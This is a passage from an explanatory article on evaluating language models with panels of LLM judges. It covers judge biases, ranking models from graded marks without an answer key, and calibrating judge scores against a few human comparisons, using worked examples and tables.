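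The reduced version made the judges agree slightly more than the full one did, but its ratings matched human scores less well than the uncorrected ratings did. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus". Without the human scores, an evaluator comparing the two versions by how closely the judges agreed would have chosen the worse one.

The last row shows that the average was a good target here, and that an evaluator who already has verdicts from all ten judges would do better to average them. UDA may be more useful to someone who trains the network with a full panel and later wants to use only one judge. The correlations cover only ten models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

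Averaging probably worked well because self-preference biases each judge differently. On the ArenaHard benchmark, some judges rated their own answers up to 90 percent above the other judges' ratings, and others up to 38 percent below. Averaging partly cancels these errors, but it would not cancel a preference for long answers that most judges share.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a simplified model of their method, UDA, moving every judge towards the panel's average cannot increase the judges' total absolute bias. However, the total may stay the same. In the first example, the judges' biases towards long answers are 0.6 and 1.4, which add up to 2.0. Moving both judges to the average gives each a bias of 1.0, so the total is still 2.0. The judges now agree perfectly, but the less biased judge's bias has risen from 0.6 to 1.0. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce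 a bias that most of the panel shares.

### Ranking models from marks without an answer key

Absolute marks can do somewhat better than this if the judges' errors follow a fixed rule. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) compare whole models using judges that grade answers on a scale with a few levels. Their main assumption is that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the answer.

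When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a judge's verdicts can rank the models as long as the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge passes 70 percent of model A's answers and 60 percent of model B's. If the judge is perfect, those are the true accuracies. If it passes 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, the true accuracies are 75 and 50 percent. The verdicts alone can't show which pair is correct, but A is better in both cases. If the judges are also candidates and their assessments of themselves are excluded, the proof that the models can be ranked needs at least two judges and four candidates.

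With three or more grades, even the order may be unidentifiable. Suppose the judge gives these marks:

| | Wrong (1) | Partly right (2) | Right (3) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, as marked | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Model B, as marked | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.7 |
| Model A, if the judge fails half of the partly right answers | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Model B, if the judge fails half of the partly right answers | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.8 |

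B is better if the marks are accurate, and A is better if the judge marks half of all partly right answers as wrong. Both explanations fit the same marks, and in both the judge treats the two models alike. Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of judges, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses how often each judge gives each grade, but not which judges agree on which answers. Using that agreement would require assuming how the judges' errors are related, and a shared bias makes their errors coincide.

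The geometry behind the title suggests that a ranking is safer when the models are far apart. Each model is a point in a triangle, located by its proportions of the three grades, and a judge's error rates define a smaller triangle that must contain all the points. Few smaller triangles fit around points that are far apart, which limits the possible rankings, but many fit around points that are close together.

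Vossler and colleagues therefore put a prior on the judges' error rates and check how much the ranking depends on it. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini judge 19 models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with right and wrong answers, their ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with 0.72 for a ranking by average marks. On MMLU Pro, average marks did slightly better (0.83 against 0.82). On Omni-MATH, which used three grades, the 95 percent intervals for the models' ranks contained the true rank only 56 percent of the time. Letting error rates vary between models raised this to 90 percent at the loosest setting.

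Equal error rates across models would rule out most of the biases in the earlier sections. Suppose models A and B are both right half the time, and every judge passes all right answers. If the judges also pass 40 percent of A's wrong answers but only 20 percent of B's, because A's sound authoritative, the pass rates are again 70 and 60 percent. A looks better only because of a bias that all the judges share.

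### Calibrating the panel with a few human comparisons

Human comparisons can provide the missing information. After removing position effects and splitting the judges' scores as HJA does, Cai and colleagues combine those scores with human comparisons in the second stage of DIAL. They assume that human scores are a weighted sum of the consensus and, optionally, the patterns of disagreement, so the human comparisons only have to determine the weights.

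In the first example, the judges disagree about length, so the pattern is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. Suppose that people's scores match true quality. They prefer W to Z with log-odds of 1.6 (83 percent of the time) and X to Y with log-odds of −0.4 (40 percent). If *a* is the weight on the average score and *c* is the weight on the length pattern, then

0.6*a* − *c* = 1.6

0.6*a* + *c* = −0.4

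The solution is *a* = 1 and *c* = −1, so people's scores equal the judges' average, minus 1.0 if the answer is long. These scores give the true order, W, Y, X, Z, which neither judge gives. We could tell from the judges' disagreement that length mattered, and we used the human comparisons to work out how much to subtract.

The two human comparisons have no answer in common, so their graph is disconnected and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit could not rank the four answers. DIAL can rank them because the consensus and the pattern connect the answers, as measured features did earlier for unlinked alternatives. Some items may not need any human comparisons.

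Cai and colleagues give the exact condition for identifying the weights. Each human comparison adds a row to a table, with one column for the difference between the two items in the consensus and one for their difference in each pattern. The table's rank must equal its number of columns. The comparisons above give the rows (0.6, −1) and (0.6, 1), so the rank is 2 and both weights are identifiable. Comparing W with X and Y with Z would give (0, −1) twice, so the rank would be 1 and those comparisons could not determine the weight on the consensus.

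### The cost of a wrong assumption

Using fewer free numbers reduces random error but adds a systematic one if people's scores don't fit the assumed form. Cai and colleagues measure both by the *excess loss*, which is how much worse an estimate predicts human comparisons than the true human scores would, measured in log loss per comparison. With *n* human comparisons, *N* items and *d* weights, the approximate excess loss is

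(*N* − 1)/(2*n*) for a fit to the human comparisons alone

*d*/(2*n*) + Δ for calibrated judge scores

where Δ is the loss that remains even with unlimited human data. Calibration wins if *n*Δ is less than (*N* − 1 − *d*)/2. Suppose there are 20 models, one weight and a Δ of 0.01:

| Human comparisons | Human data alone | Calibrated judges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| 900 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
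| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The formula treats the consensus and patterns as known exactly. In practice they come from a limited number of verdicts, which adds further error.

DIAL also has an adaptive version, which fits the human and judge data together and lets the human comparisons change the consensus itself. It sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each candidate weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

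In simulations with ten items where the assumption was true, calibration with 100 or 200 human comparisons gave an excess loss 8 to 14 times lower than the human data alone. The rank correlation with the true human order rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When the simulated people's scores also depended on the pattern of disagreement, calibrating with the consensus alone left an excess loss of about 0.04 however many comparisons people made, but including the pattern in the calibration removed this floor.

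### What the benchmarks show

On Chatbot Arena, DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human votes even when it used few human comparisons. With fewer than 800 human comparisons, a fit to human data alone didn't always exist, because some models had one-sided records. Once it existed, using the judges helped modestly. A rival method, which first ranks the models from human votes and then adjusts the judges' scores to that order, improved the rank correlation by 0.017 to 0.056. Its correlation stayed within 0.013 of adaptive DIAL's and was measurably better only with 3,200 human comparisons.

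The main version of DIAL uses only the consensus, so unless it also adapts the consensus, the human comparisons determine a single multiplier. This multiplier changes how confident the predictions are, but it can change the order of the models only by reversing it completely. In the four-answer example, it would leave W level with X and Y level with Z. Good rankings from few human votes therefore mainly show that the judges' consensus, once corrected for position, already resembled the voters' ranking, rather than that the votes corrected it. Adding patterns of disagreement brought almost no further gain on these benchmarks.

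The adaptive version helped when the consensus was less reliable. With only 2,000 judge verdicts on Chatbot Arena, the fixed version hardly improved as human comparisons increased, while the adaptive version moved towards the human ranking. The adaptive version was also much more stable when Cai and colleagues added judges that reversed other judges' verdicts, though its results were erratic when there were many such judges.

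An evaluator with enough human data can test DIAL's assumption by checking whether scores estimated from the human data alone fit those data significantly better than the calibrated scores do. Cai and colleagues ran this test separately for English and non-English prompts on Chatbot Arena, using repeated random splits of the data. With all the available non-English calibration data, the test rejected the overall consensus in every split where the human-only fit existed. When they recalculated the consensus from the judges' verdicts on non-English prompts, the test did not reject it in any split, and it predicted held-out votes better. The judges' verdicts on non-English prompts were informative, but the mostly English data had outweighed them in the overall consensus.

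An evaluator with few human labels relies most heavily on the assumption but usually can't test it this way. The test needs a human-only fit, which existed in only 4 percent of splits with 100 non-English human comparisons and in 38 percent with 200.

People may have a length bias too. If the people in the four-answer example also added 1.0 to long answers, their scores would equal the judges' average. The calibration would then give *a* = 1 and *c* = 0 and leave the length bias in place.
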